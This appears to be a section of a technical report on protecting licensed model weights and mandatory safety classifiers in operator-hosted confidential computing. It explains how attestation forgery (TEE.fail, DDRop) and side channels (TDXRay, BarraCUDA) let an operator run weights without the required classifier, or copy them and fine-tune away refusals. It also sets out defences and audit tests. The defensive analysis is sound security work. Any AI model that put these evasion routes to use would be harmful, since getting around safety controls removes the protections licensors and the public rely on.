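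Finally, the auditor should sample the answers it received, recompute the hashes from its own copies of the prompts and answers, and find the matching signed verdicts. It should also submit the same prompt several times and check that each answer has its own verdict with a different random number, so that the operator cannot reuse one verdict for requests that never reached the classifier.

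## Evidence borrowed from another machine: TEE.fail and GPU attestation

The remedies so far assume that an attestation report is genuine and describes the machine that will hold the weights, which is the fourth condition for a required safeguard. In October 2025, researchers mainly at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed how an attacker could violate this condition with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers and passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation with a report from a different computer.

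The TEE.fail attack requires physical access to a server, which an outside hacker rarely has but an operator that hosts a model in its own building always has.

### Two makers, two reports

A licensor that releases its key to a CVM with a GPU relies on composite attestation, in which Intel or AMD vouches for the CPU and NVIDIA for the GPU.

According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), an Intel TDX report contains the security level of the firmware, the CVM's attributes, its launch measurement and the measurements of software loaded later. It also has a 64-byte field that the CVM can fill with any data, often the verifier's random number. A certificate from Intel identifies the individual processor. The GPU's report shows that a genuine NVIDIA chip is running in confidential mode with approved firmware.

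Neither report shows where the machine is, and two valid reports can come from two different computers. Sending both chips the same random number proves that both reports are new, but a chip in another building can answer the same challenge.

The measured software in the CVM can connect the reports. It opens an encrypted session with the GPU, checks that the GPU at the other end signed the GPU's report, and puts a hash of that report in the free field of the CPU's report, so that the CPU's signature covers both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system of this general kind, in which a remote party checks the Intel and NVIDIA reports together and the GPU withholds its session keys until attestation succeeds.

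The link is weak because it depends entirely on the CPU, so anyone who can forge the CPU's report can also forge its claim about which GPU is attached. The general problem predates confidential GPUs. *Composite Enclaves* (2020) argued that attestation should cover attached hardware as well as the processor and its code, and warned that someone could interfere between one report and the next in a chain.

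*PRA-TLS* describes a more direct test of whether two TEEs are running on the same CPU. Both derive the same secret key from the hardware, so one can decrypt a random number the other encrypted. A TEE on another machine derives a different key and fails the test. An NVIDIA GPU can't derive an Intel CPU's key, so the test doesn't work for a CPU and a GPU, the pair a licensor cares about.

### What the researchers achieved

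In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues observed the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, so the attack seemed practical only for well-funded laboratories.

On an Intel machine with the best attestation status, "UpToDate", TEE.fail extracted the key used to authenticate the machine's attestation reports. With that key, a computer with no TEE protection could sign any TDX report, or any report for SGX, Intel's older TEE for individual programs.

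The researchers used the forged reports against two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in CVMs. One hosted code notebooks and the other was a chat interface for a language model. Both ran unprotected but passed NVIDIA's attestation with a GPU report taken from a different computer. The researchers did not need NVIDIA's signing key. They told SecurityWeek, in *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, that NVIDIA's GPU protection uses the CVM as its trust anchor, so breaking the CVM's attestation also broke the GPU's.

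Two other results show that protecting the attestation keys would not be enough. On a recent AMD server, the team extracted a signing key from a program running inside a CVM, despite a newer AMD feature that hides encrypted memory from the host. In an attack on Secret, a blockchain network that uses SGX, they extracted one node's private key from its TEE and used it to obtain the network's master key, without forging an attestation report. A model server's decryption key would be a similar target.

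None of these experiments involved licensed weights or a safety classifier. The Hacker News (2025) reported no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research.

### Why memory encryption did not prevent it

The root cause is deterministic encryption. Current server TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext. Someone who can watch the memory can't read the data directly but can see when a value repeats, which can be enough to work out a key. The encryption also has no replay protection, so the processor cannot tell whether the data it reads is the latest version.

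Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers had stronger memory encryption, but according to Chuang and colleagues it supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. Server versions support up to a terabyte. The 16-gigabyte classifier in the earlier examples would have needed about 30 times the old limit, so chipmakers had good reason to accept weaker encryption in exchange for more protected memory.

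Intel told the researchers it cannot fix the memory encryption in current processors with a microcode update. Software can hide some of the repetition in the encrypted data, but The Hacker News reported that this is likely to be expensive. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

### What a forged report would give an operator

In a licensed deployment, an operator could forge a CPU report containing the exact measurement the licensor approved, including the hash of the classifier. That report and a GPU report borrowed from another machine would together satisfy the release policy. The key-release authority would then send the weights' key over a secure channel to an ordinary program that the operator controls.

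From then on, the operator could run the weights without any of the required safeguards. The refusal rules, signed settings and signed verdicts recommended in the earlier cases are all parts of the approved workload, which this operator never has to start. Withdrawing the key later would not recover the weights.

Better binding between the CPU and GPU would not fix this, because the key is released to the CVM, which runs on the CPU. An operator with a forged CPU report needs a GPU report only because the policy requires one. Releasing the key directly to the GPU, so that the CPU never held the unencrypted weights, might keep the weights secret. But software on the CPU would still control which requests run, and the operator could substitute a program that leaves out the classifier.

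Forgery also increases the number of possible attackers. If the release policy accepts any up-to-date Intel processor, an attacker can use a key stolen from one server anywhere to forge a report for any licensee's deployment. The attacker would still have to reach the key service and pass its other checks.

### DDRop and Mior

TEE.fail only observes memory, whereas DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, interferes with it. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) made a server keep reading old data as though it were current. On Intel TDX, they replaced the launch measurement of a CVM they controlled with that of a trusted workload. The real processor then signed a report containing the false measurement, so they did not have to steal a key.

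The researchers also switched on debugging in another party's CVM, with a 50% chance of success per attempt. They copied the CVM's memory and then restored the original state, leaving its attestation status unchanged. For a licensor, the outcome would resemble that of the TDX migration flaw. An optional, stronger TDX mode prevents the attack on another party's CVM but not the forged measurement, so it offers little protection against an operator, who can always start its own CVM.

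DDRop is the first active attack of its kind on the type of memory in today's cloud servers, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The parts cost $159, and the attacker needs one brief visit to the machine and can do the rest in software.

Physical security would not stop every forgery. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD SEV-SNP that lets a malicious host read and change a CVM's memory or forge valid attestation reports. A server in a well-guarded building can still have a malicious host, so a licensor that knows where the server is also has to follow AMD's security notices.

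### Intel's and AMD's position

Intel and AMD both say attacks like TEE.fail are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change Intel's earlier statement on physical attacks, and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD does not plan to provide mitigations.

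This position is consistent with what the companies had already published. They designed server TEEs for data centres, where the company running the building keeps intruders away from the machines. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that memory encryption still protects against someone who removes a memory module and tries to read it. A customer that rents machines from a large cloud provider gets roughly the protection that Intel and AMD describe.

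AMD has sometimes released updates that its threat model doesn't require. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for another attack that needs physical access, and calls them defence in depth. AMD declined to release any for an earlier attack, described in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

On-premises licensing uses the hardware outside these limits, and NVIDIA's reference architecture has the same exclusion. A licensor that cites "hardware-enforced" protection in a contract with an on-premises operator therefore claims more than any of the three chipmakers promises.

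### Lists of known processors

Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept attestations only from a list of CPUs known to be in secure places. This works because the manufacturer's certificate ties each attestation key to one chip. An attacker who steals a key from an unlisted server can forge the measurement in a report, but can't make the certificate name a different processor.

*TEE Anchor* implements the list as certificates. The organisation that manages a group of machines signs each CPU's unique identifier, and the verifier compares the signed identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. The check added about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel systems. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate when it sells a machine or suspects tampering, without waiting for the chipmaker.

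The same idea helps with diverted connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar found that an attacker could silently redirect an attested connection to a compromised machine. They tested seven ways of binding attestation evidence to a connection, and none prevented relay attacks. Meta's Private Processing was among the affected systems. An audit had found that its attestation was not tied to known machines, a problem Meta had only partly resolved.

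*TEE Anchor* argues that a diverted connection is dangerous only if it ends at a machine that someone can physically attack. If the verifier accepts only machines in secure buildings, the diversion does little harm. This argument depends on the buildings being secure, and *TEE Anchor* explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the machines the verifier accepts.

An on-premises operator has physical access to its own servers, so a list of approved CPUs cannot stop it from attacking a server on the list. The list is still useful because it excludes keys stolen from everyone else's servers, and a forged report would identify the machine whose key the attacker had used. The licensor should record the CPUs itself at installation, together with the GPU attached to each. A report from a GPU recorded with a different CPU would then fail the policy. An operator could still combine a forged CPU report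 with a genuine report from the right GPU.

### Proof of ownership and location

Intel's answer is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a July draft, sets out the format. Owners, cloud companies or fleet managers sign the endorsements rather than Intel, so the licensor has to decide separately whether to trust the signer.

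Old endorsements are a weak point because the draft has no way to revoke a single endorsement and relies mainly on expiry dates. Intel's tool sets a default lifetime of five years, during which a server could change owners several times. The draft recommends a factory reset when ownership changes, which gives the machine a new identity, but the seller has to remember to do it. Licensors should insist on a much shorter endorsement lifetime.

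AMD has a narrower equivalent. It can give a cloud provider signing keys that link a machine's reports to that provider. *TEE Anchor* points out that AMD intends this for cloud providers and that its documentation does not make clear that other organisations can use it.

*Proof of Cloud* proposes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records what software a computer has started. The infrastructure provider certifies the TPM. The confidential virtual machine (CVM) includes a hash of the TPM's signing key in its attestation report, and the verifier checks that the CVM's and TPM's startup records match. An attacker who runs a CVM at home and borrows TPM evidence from a cloud server should fail these checks.

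Unlike POE, DCEA can also verify the host's software when a customer rents a whole server, but it is harder to deploy. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, written by DCEA's designers, says that providers must expose their TPMs and support a measured startup, which some may not want to do. The prototype runs on Intel TDX in Google Cloud. AMD's processors lack some of the runtime measurements the design needs.

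Neither method removes the need to trust whoever controls the building. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party that would lose more from a scandal than it could gain from an attack. That assumption is sensible when a large cloud company hosts a model for a bank. But if the bank hosts the model itself, a POE would correctly show that the bank owns the machine, and with DCEA the bank would be certifying its own TPM.

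The Proof of Cloud Alliance tries to spread this trust across several organisations. According to *TEE Anchor*, its members keep a shared registry of processors and their locations. To register a machine, members may visit it in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags, and each new entry needs a majority vote. This gives the licensor independent evidence of where the machine was when it joined the registry. However, registration is slower than issuing a certificate, and the operator still has the machine afterwards.

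### Seals, inspections and cameras

Physical checks are the only remedies here that directly address an operator opening its own server. A numbered seal shows whether someone has opened the case, an inspection can find an added device, and a camera can show who approached the machine and when. These checks can all detect tampering too late, because an attacker who has copied the weights no longer needs the server.

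Suppose an inspector makes 12 unannounced visits a year on random days. The chance of at least one visit while a device is in place is about 3% if the operator leaves it there for one day and about 64% if it stays for 30 days. De Meulemeester and colleagues say their device takes minutes to install, so a careful operator could keep the exposure short.

Cameras cover the time between visits, but the operator usually controls their power and network. A licensor would have to receive the feed directly and stop the service if it is lost. Continuous approval, as discussed in the Azure case, could do this by letting the workload's permission expire when the feed stops. But an operator that already had the weights could ignore the expiry.

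These measures work better when someone other than the operator has custody of the machine. The licensor could require a locked cage in a commercial data centre, with access only when the operator and an independent guard are both present. The licensor then has to trust the inspector, the guard and the maker of the seals. Many customers will accept a cage more readily than a public cloud, but it won't suit those that want the machine in their own building.

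A contract adds some deterrence. Flashbots argues that weak protection against physical attacks hardly matters in ordinary cloud hosting because the parties know each other and can go to court. A licensor also knows its operator, and a hospital would be foolish to risk its reputation to escape a content filter. But a court can only act on a theft that someone discovers, and damages will not make the weights secret again. The argument from deterrence is also much weaker for an operator that a foreign government could compel, or one close to bankruptcy.

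### A direct hardware link between CPU and GPU

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is an industry standard for connecting a device such as a GPU directly to a CVM. The CVM authenticates the device and communicates with it over an encrypted link, so the host cannot substitute another device undetected. Intel's technology for such connections is TDX Connect, which is listed in its platform security report (Intel, 2026).

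This would give a licensor a better foundation for composite attestation than two separate reports. The licensor would have to trust only the CPU and GPU makers, which it already does, and an operator should not be able to swap an attested GPU for another one using software alone. But the licensor still learns about the link through the CPU's attestation, so an operator with a stolen Intel key could report a link that does not exist.

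The table compares the remedies when the operator owns the building. Several entries are inferences, since none of the sources examines safety classifiers in this setting.

| Remedy | What it proves | Whom the licensor must trust | Value when the operator owns the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU list | The report's certificate belongs to a known chip | Whoever recorded the chip | Excludes other people's machines, but not an attack on a listed one |
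| POE | A named owner has an endorsement for the machine | The signer | Very little, because the suspected party is the owner |
| DCEA | The CVM and a certified TPM share a machine | The infrastructure provider | Very little, unless someone independent certifies the TPM and guards the machine |
| Independent registry | Witnesses placed the chip at a site | The registry's members | Confirms the starting location |
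| Seals and inspections | Nobody had visibly tampered by the time of the check | The inspector | Deters tampering, but may reveal it too late |
| Cameras | What happened in view while they were recording | Whoever controls the feed | Useful if the operator does not control it |
| TDISP | The CVM has a direct link to an authenticated GPU | The CPU and GPU makers | Stops a GPU swap by software, but not a forged CPU report |

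If unrestricted use of a model could cause serious harm, none of these measures is sufficient in a building the operator controls. The licensor should keep such a model on its own machines or with a host that has no incentive to remove the safeguard. For less dangerous models, a CPU list, recorded GPU pairs, seals and a contract with heavy penalties may reduce the risk enough. The licensor should price that licence assuming it could lose the weights.

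### Changes by the chipmakers in 2026

Intel has made the most relevant changes, which help verifiers identify machines but do not repair the memory encryption. Besides the July draft, it has released a tool that extracts the identifiers needed for an endorsement. Benny_Intel announced the tool on Intel's forum in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*.

In October, Intel also announced that it would end SGX after its upcoming Diamond Rapids processors and focus on TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s and add trusted device connections to TDX. TDX currently uses SGX programs to sign its attestation reports, so Intel will presumably need a new signing method, and licensors will have to update their verifiers.

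AMD announced tamper-resistant chips in November, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. The chips belong to its Versal line, not the EPYC server processors that run CVMs. The announcement suggests AMD sees a market for physical protection, but a licensor can't use these chips to secure a large model today.

NVIDIA's Blackwell systems encrypt the links between GPUs as well as the link to the CPU, which protects weights spread over several GPUs. This encryption does not stop TEE.fail, which targets the CPU's memory.

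### Testing for borrowed evidence

An auditor can test most of the release policy without attacking any hardware, using a test key in place of the real one. The auditor first presents a valid CPU report with a valid GPU report from a different machine. The key-release authority should refuse, even if both machines are on the licensor's list. It should also refuse a genuine, fully updated CPU that is not on the list, and a listed CPU whose certificate or endorsement has expired or been withdrawn.

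To simulate the use of a stolen key, the auditor can set up a separate copy of the verifier that trusts a test certificate authority. The auditor then signs a false report that contains an approved measurement and the identity of an unlisted chip. If the verifier accepts it, the policy checks only the measurement. A second false report with a listed chip's identity will probably pass. The licensor should see the second result before deciding which models to ship, because it shows what an operator could do after successfully attacking its own server.

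The key-release log can reveal some borrowed reports in normal use. If one GPU's identity appears in two running workloads on different CPUs, at least one workload is not using the GPU it claims. The authority should refuse the second request and alert the licensor. An operator could avoid this check by borrowing reports from an idle GPU, so the licensor should also ask the operator to account for every listed GPU that is not in service.

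## Reading model weights through side channels

An operator can obtain the weights' decryption key by forging an attestation report. A side channel could instead let the operator read the key, or the weights themselves, from a genuine workload on an approved machine.

This would break the fifth condition for a required safeguard, that the weights exist nowhere else. The controls around the licensed model would not apply to the copy. Developers also train many models to refuse dangerous requests, and a copy would refuse them too. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing, which takes far less computing power than the original training.

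### Users' text, weights and keys

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, found that one side channel, a processor's cache, can expose the prompts and answers of a language model running on a local machine. This is a serious privacy failure, but it doesn't give the operator a copy of the model or disable the classifier. It does weaken the earlier tests that rely on secret phrases, because the operator may be able to read those phrases.

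A leak of the weights directly defeats the licence. The attacker may want an exact copy or settle for a substitute that behaves much the same.

Keys are tiny compared with the weights, and the most valuable one decrypts them. The operator already stores the encrypted weights on its own disks, so that key would give it a perfect copy. If a separate classifier signs its verdicts, an operator with the signing key could also approve any text it liked.

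Attackers can also recover a model's architecture, meaning the number, type and arrangement of its layers. *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) did this for models inside Intel's SGX with 94% to 97% accuracy, depending on the software library. An architecture cannot answer a prompt without weights, but many attacks on weights require knowing the architecture.

### HyperTheft: imitating a model from encrypted memory

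The deterministic encryption that TEE.fail exploited also allowed software attacks. On some AMD systems, the host could read the encrypted memory and see when a value repeated. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used these repetitions to imitate small models running under AMD's SEV.

They did not try to recover exact weights, because this channel reveals only part of the information. A program loads the weights into memory before the model runs, and the repetitions come from a small share of the intermediate results, which depend on the weights only indirectly. Cryptographic software, by contrast, can write values that depend directly on each bit of a key, so the same channel can expose a whole key.

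The researchers therefore used models of their own to train a separate network to turn a pattern of repetitions into weights for a substitute model that did the same job as the target. They needed to observe only one run of the target for a task with two possible answers, and at least ten runs for a task with ten possible answers.

These results are weaker evidence about real servers than they first appear. The researchers simulated the measurements for most of the models because their tool did not work with AMD's latest firmware. They put only part of the largest model, a vision transformer, inside the TEE. Park and colleagues also point out that a microcode patch can mitigate the leak.

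The method would be hard to extend to language models. When there are more than two possible answers, it builds a separate substitute for each, and Llama 3.2 chooses each piece of text from a vocabulary of 128,256.

### TDXRay: reading prompts inside Intel TDX

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) studied what a malicious host can learn about a CVM on current Intel processors. The host manages the CVM's memory and shares the processor's cache with the CVM, so it can work out which parts of memory the CVM is using, and when, even though it cannot read that memory.

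Before a language model processes a prompt, software divides the text into short pieces called tokens and looks each one up in a table. The location of each lookup depends on the text. By observing the lookups for a single prompt, the researchers recovered text that was on average 91.5% similar to the original for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. They recovered more than half of the 500 test questions perfectly. These figures assume the attacker has already located the table in memory, which took about six hours for Llama.

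The models ran entirely on the CPU, but a confidential GPU would not necessarily have protected the prompts. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) explain on the project's website that the leak occurs on the CPU before the model starts running. They reported it in November 2025 to Intel and to companies that rely on confidential computing for AI, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

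The researchers also recovered an encryption key, but no weights. The key came from a type of encryption software that security researchers use as a standard benchmark because its table lookups depend on the key. Yuan and colleagues explain that weights are harder to recover this way because a neural network usually performs the same operations on the same memory locations whatever its weights are.

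*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes an attack on SGX that exploits functions whose memory use depends on the values they process. The attack recovered the first layer of a small network almost exactly. A licensor therefore can't assume that every machine-learning library hides the weights equally well.

### Electromagnetic attacks on GPUs

Chips emit weak electromagnetic signals that vary with the data they process. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used these signals to recover weights from NVIDIA's Jetson devices, small computers for products such as cameras and drones. The attacker must open the device and already know the model's architecture.

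Collecting and preparing the measurements took about two days on one device and up to 12 days on another. After that, each weight took five or six minutes to compute. At five minutes each, a trillion weights would take 9.5 million years on one computer, or 9.5 years on a million computers. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of measurements needed from BarraCUDA's millions to hundreds of thousands, and extended the attack to the specialised circuits that most large models use. However, they simplified the task by choosing the network's inputs, and they say choosing inputs this way will not work against language models, which first convert each token into a fixed list of numbers.

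The same team also measured a consumer GPU running a small language model, from a metre away and through glass. For each of three weights, they assumed they already knew seven others and used two million measurements to try to identify the eighth from 5,106 possible values. The correct value ranked first in one test, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. The researchers describe the result as a proof of concept that is not yet practical to exploit.

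Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, tested whether attacks like these could recover a whole network. They simulated the measurements, at first without noise. They needed 5,000 measurements to make a useful copy of an eight-layer network and 20,000 for an 11-layer network, but 200,000 were not enough for a 21-layer network.

They then added noise at a level estimated from BarraCUDA. With 12.24 million measurements, they recovered 34% of the weights in the first layer of a trained network, but only 1.7% in the second, or about five of 288 weights. Mistakes in one layer make the next harder to recover. When they supplied the correct earlier values, as the BarraCUDA team had done, their simulation recovered far more and matched the earlier results.

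The table shows how little of a model each experiment recovered.

| Experiment | Target and access | Model | What the researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperTheft, Yuan and colleagues | AMD SEV, through host software | Small networks, and the attention layers of a vision transformer | No exact weights. Substitutes were 77% to 97% accurate on two-answer tasks |
| *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* | Intel SGX, through host software | A small network | All first-layer weights, with an average error under 1% |
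| TDXRay, Hornetz and colleagues | Intel TDX, through host software | Two language models with 1 billion parameters each | Prompts and an encryption key, but no weights |
| BarraCUDA, Horvath and colleagues | Jetson GPUs, with the device open | Image-recognition networks | About 86% of one layer and 76% of the next, according to the later simulation, with earlier values supplied |
| Kraken, Horvath and colleagues | A Jetson GPU, with the chip exposed | A two-layer network | All 288 weights in the first layer |
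| Kraken, from a distance | A consumer GPU, from a metre away | A language model with 1 billion parameters | Likely values for three weights, with seven others known in each test |

### Attacks on data-centre GPUs

None of these experiments recovered the weights of a large language model from a data-centre GPU in confidential mode. In November 2026, Qaiss and colleagues still called recovering all of a model's exact weights under realistic conditions an open challenge, and they thought current techniques were unlikely to scale to large language models. Because their work concerns small devices, a published attack on a data-centre GPU could still exist, but their assessment makes that unlikely.

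Published side-channel research is limited evidence of how much a data-centre GPU leaks. Small devices are easier to open and measure, and an operator that read the weights from a larger device would have good reason not to disclose it.

A model described as "TEE-protected" may run only partly inside the TEE. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) concerns designs in which the TEE handles only part of the work and an ordinary, untrusted GPU does the rest. An attack on such a design does not show that someone has broken a GPU in confidential mode.

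### Why keys are the likelier target

The time a leak takes is the size of the secret divided by the rate at which it leaks. A model with one trillion one-byte parameters occupies 1 terabyte. At 1 kilobyte a second, copying it would take a billion seconds, or about 32 years. A 32-byte key would take about 0.03 seconds. The rates in the table are illustrative, and none of the experiments measured them for a licensed model.

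| Secret | Size | At 1 bit an hour | At 1 kilobyte a second | At 1 megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 1 trillion parameters | 1 terabyte | About 900 million years | 32 years | 12 days |
| Model with 8 billion parameters | 8 gigabytes | About 7 million years | 93 days | 2.2 hours |
| Small set of added weights | 100 megabytes | About 91,000 years | 28 hours | 100 seconds |
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | 11 days | 0.03 seconds | Under a millisecond |

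An operator could extract a 256-bit key in about 11 days through a side channel that leaks only one bit an hour, but extracting the weights of even a small model at that rate would take far too long to be practical.

A partly recovered key is also easier to complete than a partly recovered set of weights. If an attacker is missing only 16 of a key's 256 bits, a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities on the encrypted weights. There is no such simple check for a missing weight. In noise-free simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, recovering an AES encryption key took fewer than ten measurements, whereas an attack on even a simple neural network could take more than 150,000.

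The 32-year estimate can still mislead because it assumes one machine and a particular leak rate. A channel a thousand times faster would reduce it to 12 days, as would a thousand machines that each leaked a different part of the model at the original rate. An operator with ten such machines would need a little over three years.

Many licensed models are also much smaller than a trillion parameters. Some developers take an open model and train a small set of additional weights for a particular task, a method called LoRA. Kraken points out that an attacker then needs only the additional weights. Stealing them adds only the risk from what they let the model do, because anyone can already run the open model without a classifier.

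An attacker also does not always need an exact copy. Qaiss and colleagues found that making a copy with similar accuracy took far fewer measurements than making an exact one. Yuan and colleagues suggest starting from partly recovered weights and training the copy on the original model's answers. An operator could collect many of these answers if its customers let it see them.

Yuan and colleagues also warn that a few wrong weights among millions can make a model useless, but the evidence comes from attacks that deliberately change the weights where errors do the most damage. Qaiss and colleagues made approximate copies that often worked despite their errors, so a licensor shouldn't rely on small mistakes to spoil a stolen model.

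Other factors make the estimate too short. If noise forced an attacker to read every byte 100 times, the estimate would rise from 32 years to 3,200. Some weights might not leak at all. The calculation does not apply to flaws that expose memory directly, such as the TDX migration flaw.

### Defences and what they cost

**Constant-time code.** Code is constant-time if the operations it performs, and the memory locations it uses, do not depend on secret data. Good cryptographic libraries already work this way, so protecting the weights' encryption key should take little extra work.

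Protecting prompts adds more overhead. Hornetz and colleagues replaced the token table with one whose lookups all look the same to the host. Each lookup took 53 to 369 times as long but still only microseconds, so for short prompts the delay is small compared with the time the model takes to answer.

Constant-time code does not stop every side channel. The models in HyperTheft already accessed memory in the same order on every run, but their encrypted values still leaked information. Electromagnetic signals also depend on the data being processed.

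**Ciphertext hiding** stops the host's software from reading encrypted memory. Intel TDX returns a fixed pattern when the host tries, and AMD has added a similar feature. Ciphertext hiding blocks the software route that HyperTheft used, but not TDXRay, which does not need to read the encrypted data. It also does not stop someone with physical access from observing the memory bus, which is how TEE.fail extracted attestation keys. A licensor that requires ciphertext hiding must turn away operators whose machines are too old to support it.

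**Short-lived keys.** The workload needs the key only while it loads the weights, and can then erase it. If loading takes 15 minutes and the operator restarts the workload once a week, a channel that leaks one bit an hour would need 1,024 restarts, or almost 20 years, to reveal the key. But an operator that restarted the workload continuously could get the key in 11 days.

The key-release authority should therefore limit how often it releases the same key, and investigate any unexplained rise in restarts. When a key reaches its limit, the licensor can encrypt the weights under a new one, so an operator who has read part of the old key gets no further chance to read the rest. For a large model, the licensor must then send the operator another terabyte. Short-lived keys do not help against a channel that leaks the whole key in 0.03 seconds. They also do not protect the decrypted weights, which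 stay in memory after the workload has erased the key.

**Split keys.** Two organisations can each hold half of a key, so that a corrupt administrator at either one cannot release it alone. But the CVM normally has to combine the halves to decrypt the weights, and a side channel could reveal the key there. If a model runs on several machines, the licensor can give each machine a key to only its own part of the weights. One leaked key then exposes only that part, though an operator that owns all the machines can attack each in turn.

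Masking splits a secret into random-looking parts and calculates with those parts without recombining them. Kraken predicts that masking would make attacks at close range much harder. Masking is practical for a cryptographic key, but applying it to every multiplication in a large model would at least double the computation.

According to the Kraken team, metal shielding would stop attackers from picking up signals at a distance. It is much less useful against someone who can open the case, as an operator with an on-premises licence can. Under such a licence, shielding therefore does more to protect the operator from its neighbours than to protect the licensor from the operator.

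**Limits on outgoing data.** A limit on outgoing data helps against malicious or faulty code inside the workload that tries to send the weights out. It does not stop the attacks described here, because the attacker gets the secret by observing the hardware and does not need to send it over the network. If the service normally sends 10 million answers a day at 2 kilobytes each, or 20 gigabytes a day, code that replaced all of those answers with pieces of the weights could send out a terabyte in 50 days. A limit below that volume would slow the code down but might also block legitimate answers, and a 32-byte key would still fit in a single answer.

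**Monitoring inside the CVM.** TDXRay causes unusual numbers of memory interruptions and cache misses, which software inside the CVM can count. Hornetz and colleagues suggest comparing these counts with those from normal operation. A licensed workload could stop if the counts rise sharply. However, a busy server may cause false alarms, and a key can leak before the attack is detected.

Licensors should protect the key first, with constant-time code, ciphertext hiding and a limit on key releases. These measures take little effort compared with protecting every calculation in the model, but they do not stop the physical attacks described earlier.

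### Who has to fix it

According to Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a security notice, software inside the TEE can mitigate the attack if its developers follow Intel's guidance on side channels. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) describes the techniques as known behaviour outside AMD's threat model and recommends constant-time algorithms. NVIDIA also excludes side channels from its threat model, as noted earlier.

There is a good case for this position, because the programmer has information about which data is secret that the processor lacks. Making every operation take the same time and use memory in the same way would slow down all software to protect a small part of it. Developers of cryptographic libraries have accepted this duty for years.

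Hornetz and colleagues object that most application developers lack practical tools to find these leaks, let alone fix them. Many of the signals are undocumented and differ between processors. The prompts in their experiment leaked from a lookup table in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models. Few developers would think of that table as security code.

Some remedies are also available only to the chipmaker. One of TDXRay's methods uses functions that let the host block and unblock parts of a CVM's memory. These functions support features such as live migration, but Intel offers no way to turn them off for a CVM that does not need them. A licensor that refuses migratable CVMs, as suggested earlier, would still face this attack. Hornetz and colleagues also propose cache changes that would block two of their other attack methods, but these require new hardware.

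The chipmakers' position is reasonable for keys, because the code that handles them is small and its developers have long experience with this problem. It is much less reasonable for a complete AI service, which combines libraries from many developers.

A licensor can't leave testing for side channels and responding to new ones to the operator, which may be the attacker. The licensor's contract with the supplier of the confidential-computing software should state who tests each part and who has to respond when researchers publish a new side channel.

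### Testing for leaks

An auditor can look for leaks without trying to recover a real secret. The auditor runs the key-handling code many times on an isolated copy of the workload, sometimes with one fixed test key and sometimes with random ones. If the timing or the pattern of memory use differs between the two groups, the code leaks information about the key. BarraCUDA and Kraken used the same kind of comparison to find leaks before attempting an attack.

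The auditor should repeat the test on each processor model the licence allows, and after each change to the libraries or the compiler, because a compiler can turn constant-time source code into a program that is not constant-time. A test build should also let the auditor search the CVM's memory for the test key after the weights have loaded, to check whether the workload has erased it.

To test the key-release limit, the auditor restarts the workload until it reaches the permitted number of releases. The authority should refuse the next request and alert the licensor. Deleting the workload and recreating it under another name should not reset the count.

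Passing these tests shows only that the auditor found no leak through the channels it measured. The licensor should test again when researchers publish a new channel, and should be ready to stop releasing keys to affected machines until it has the results.
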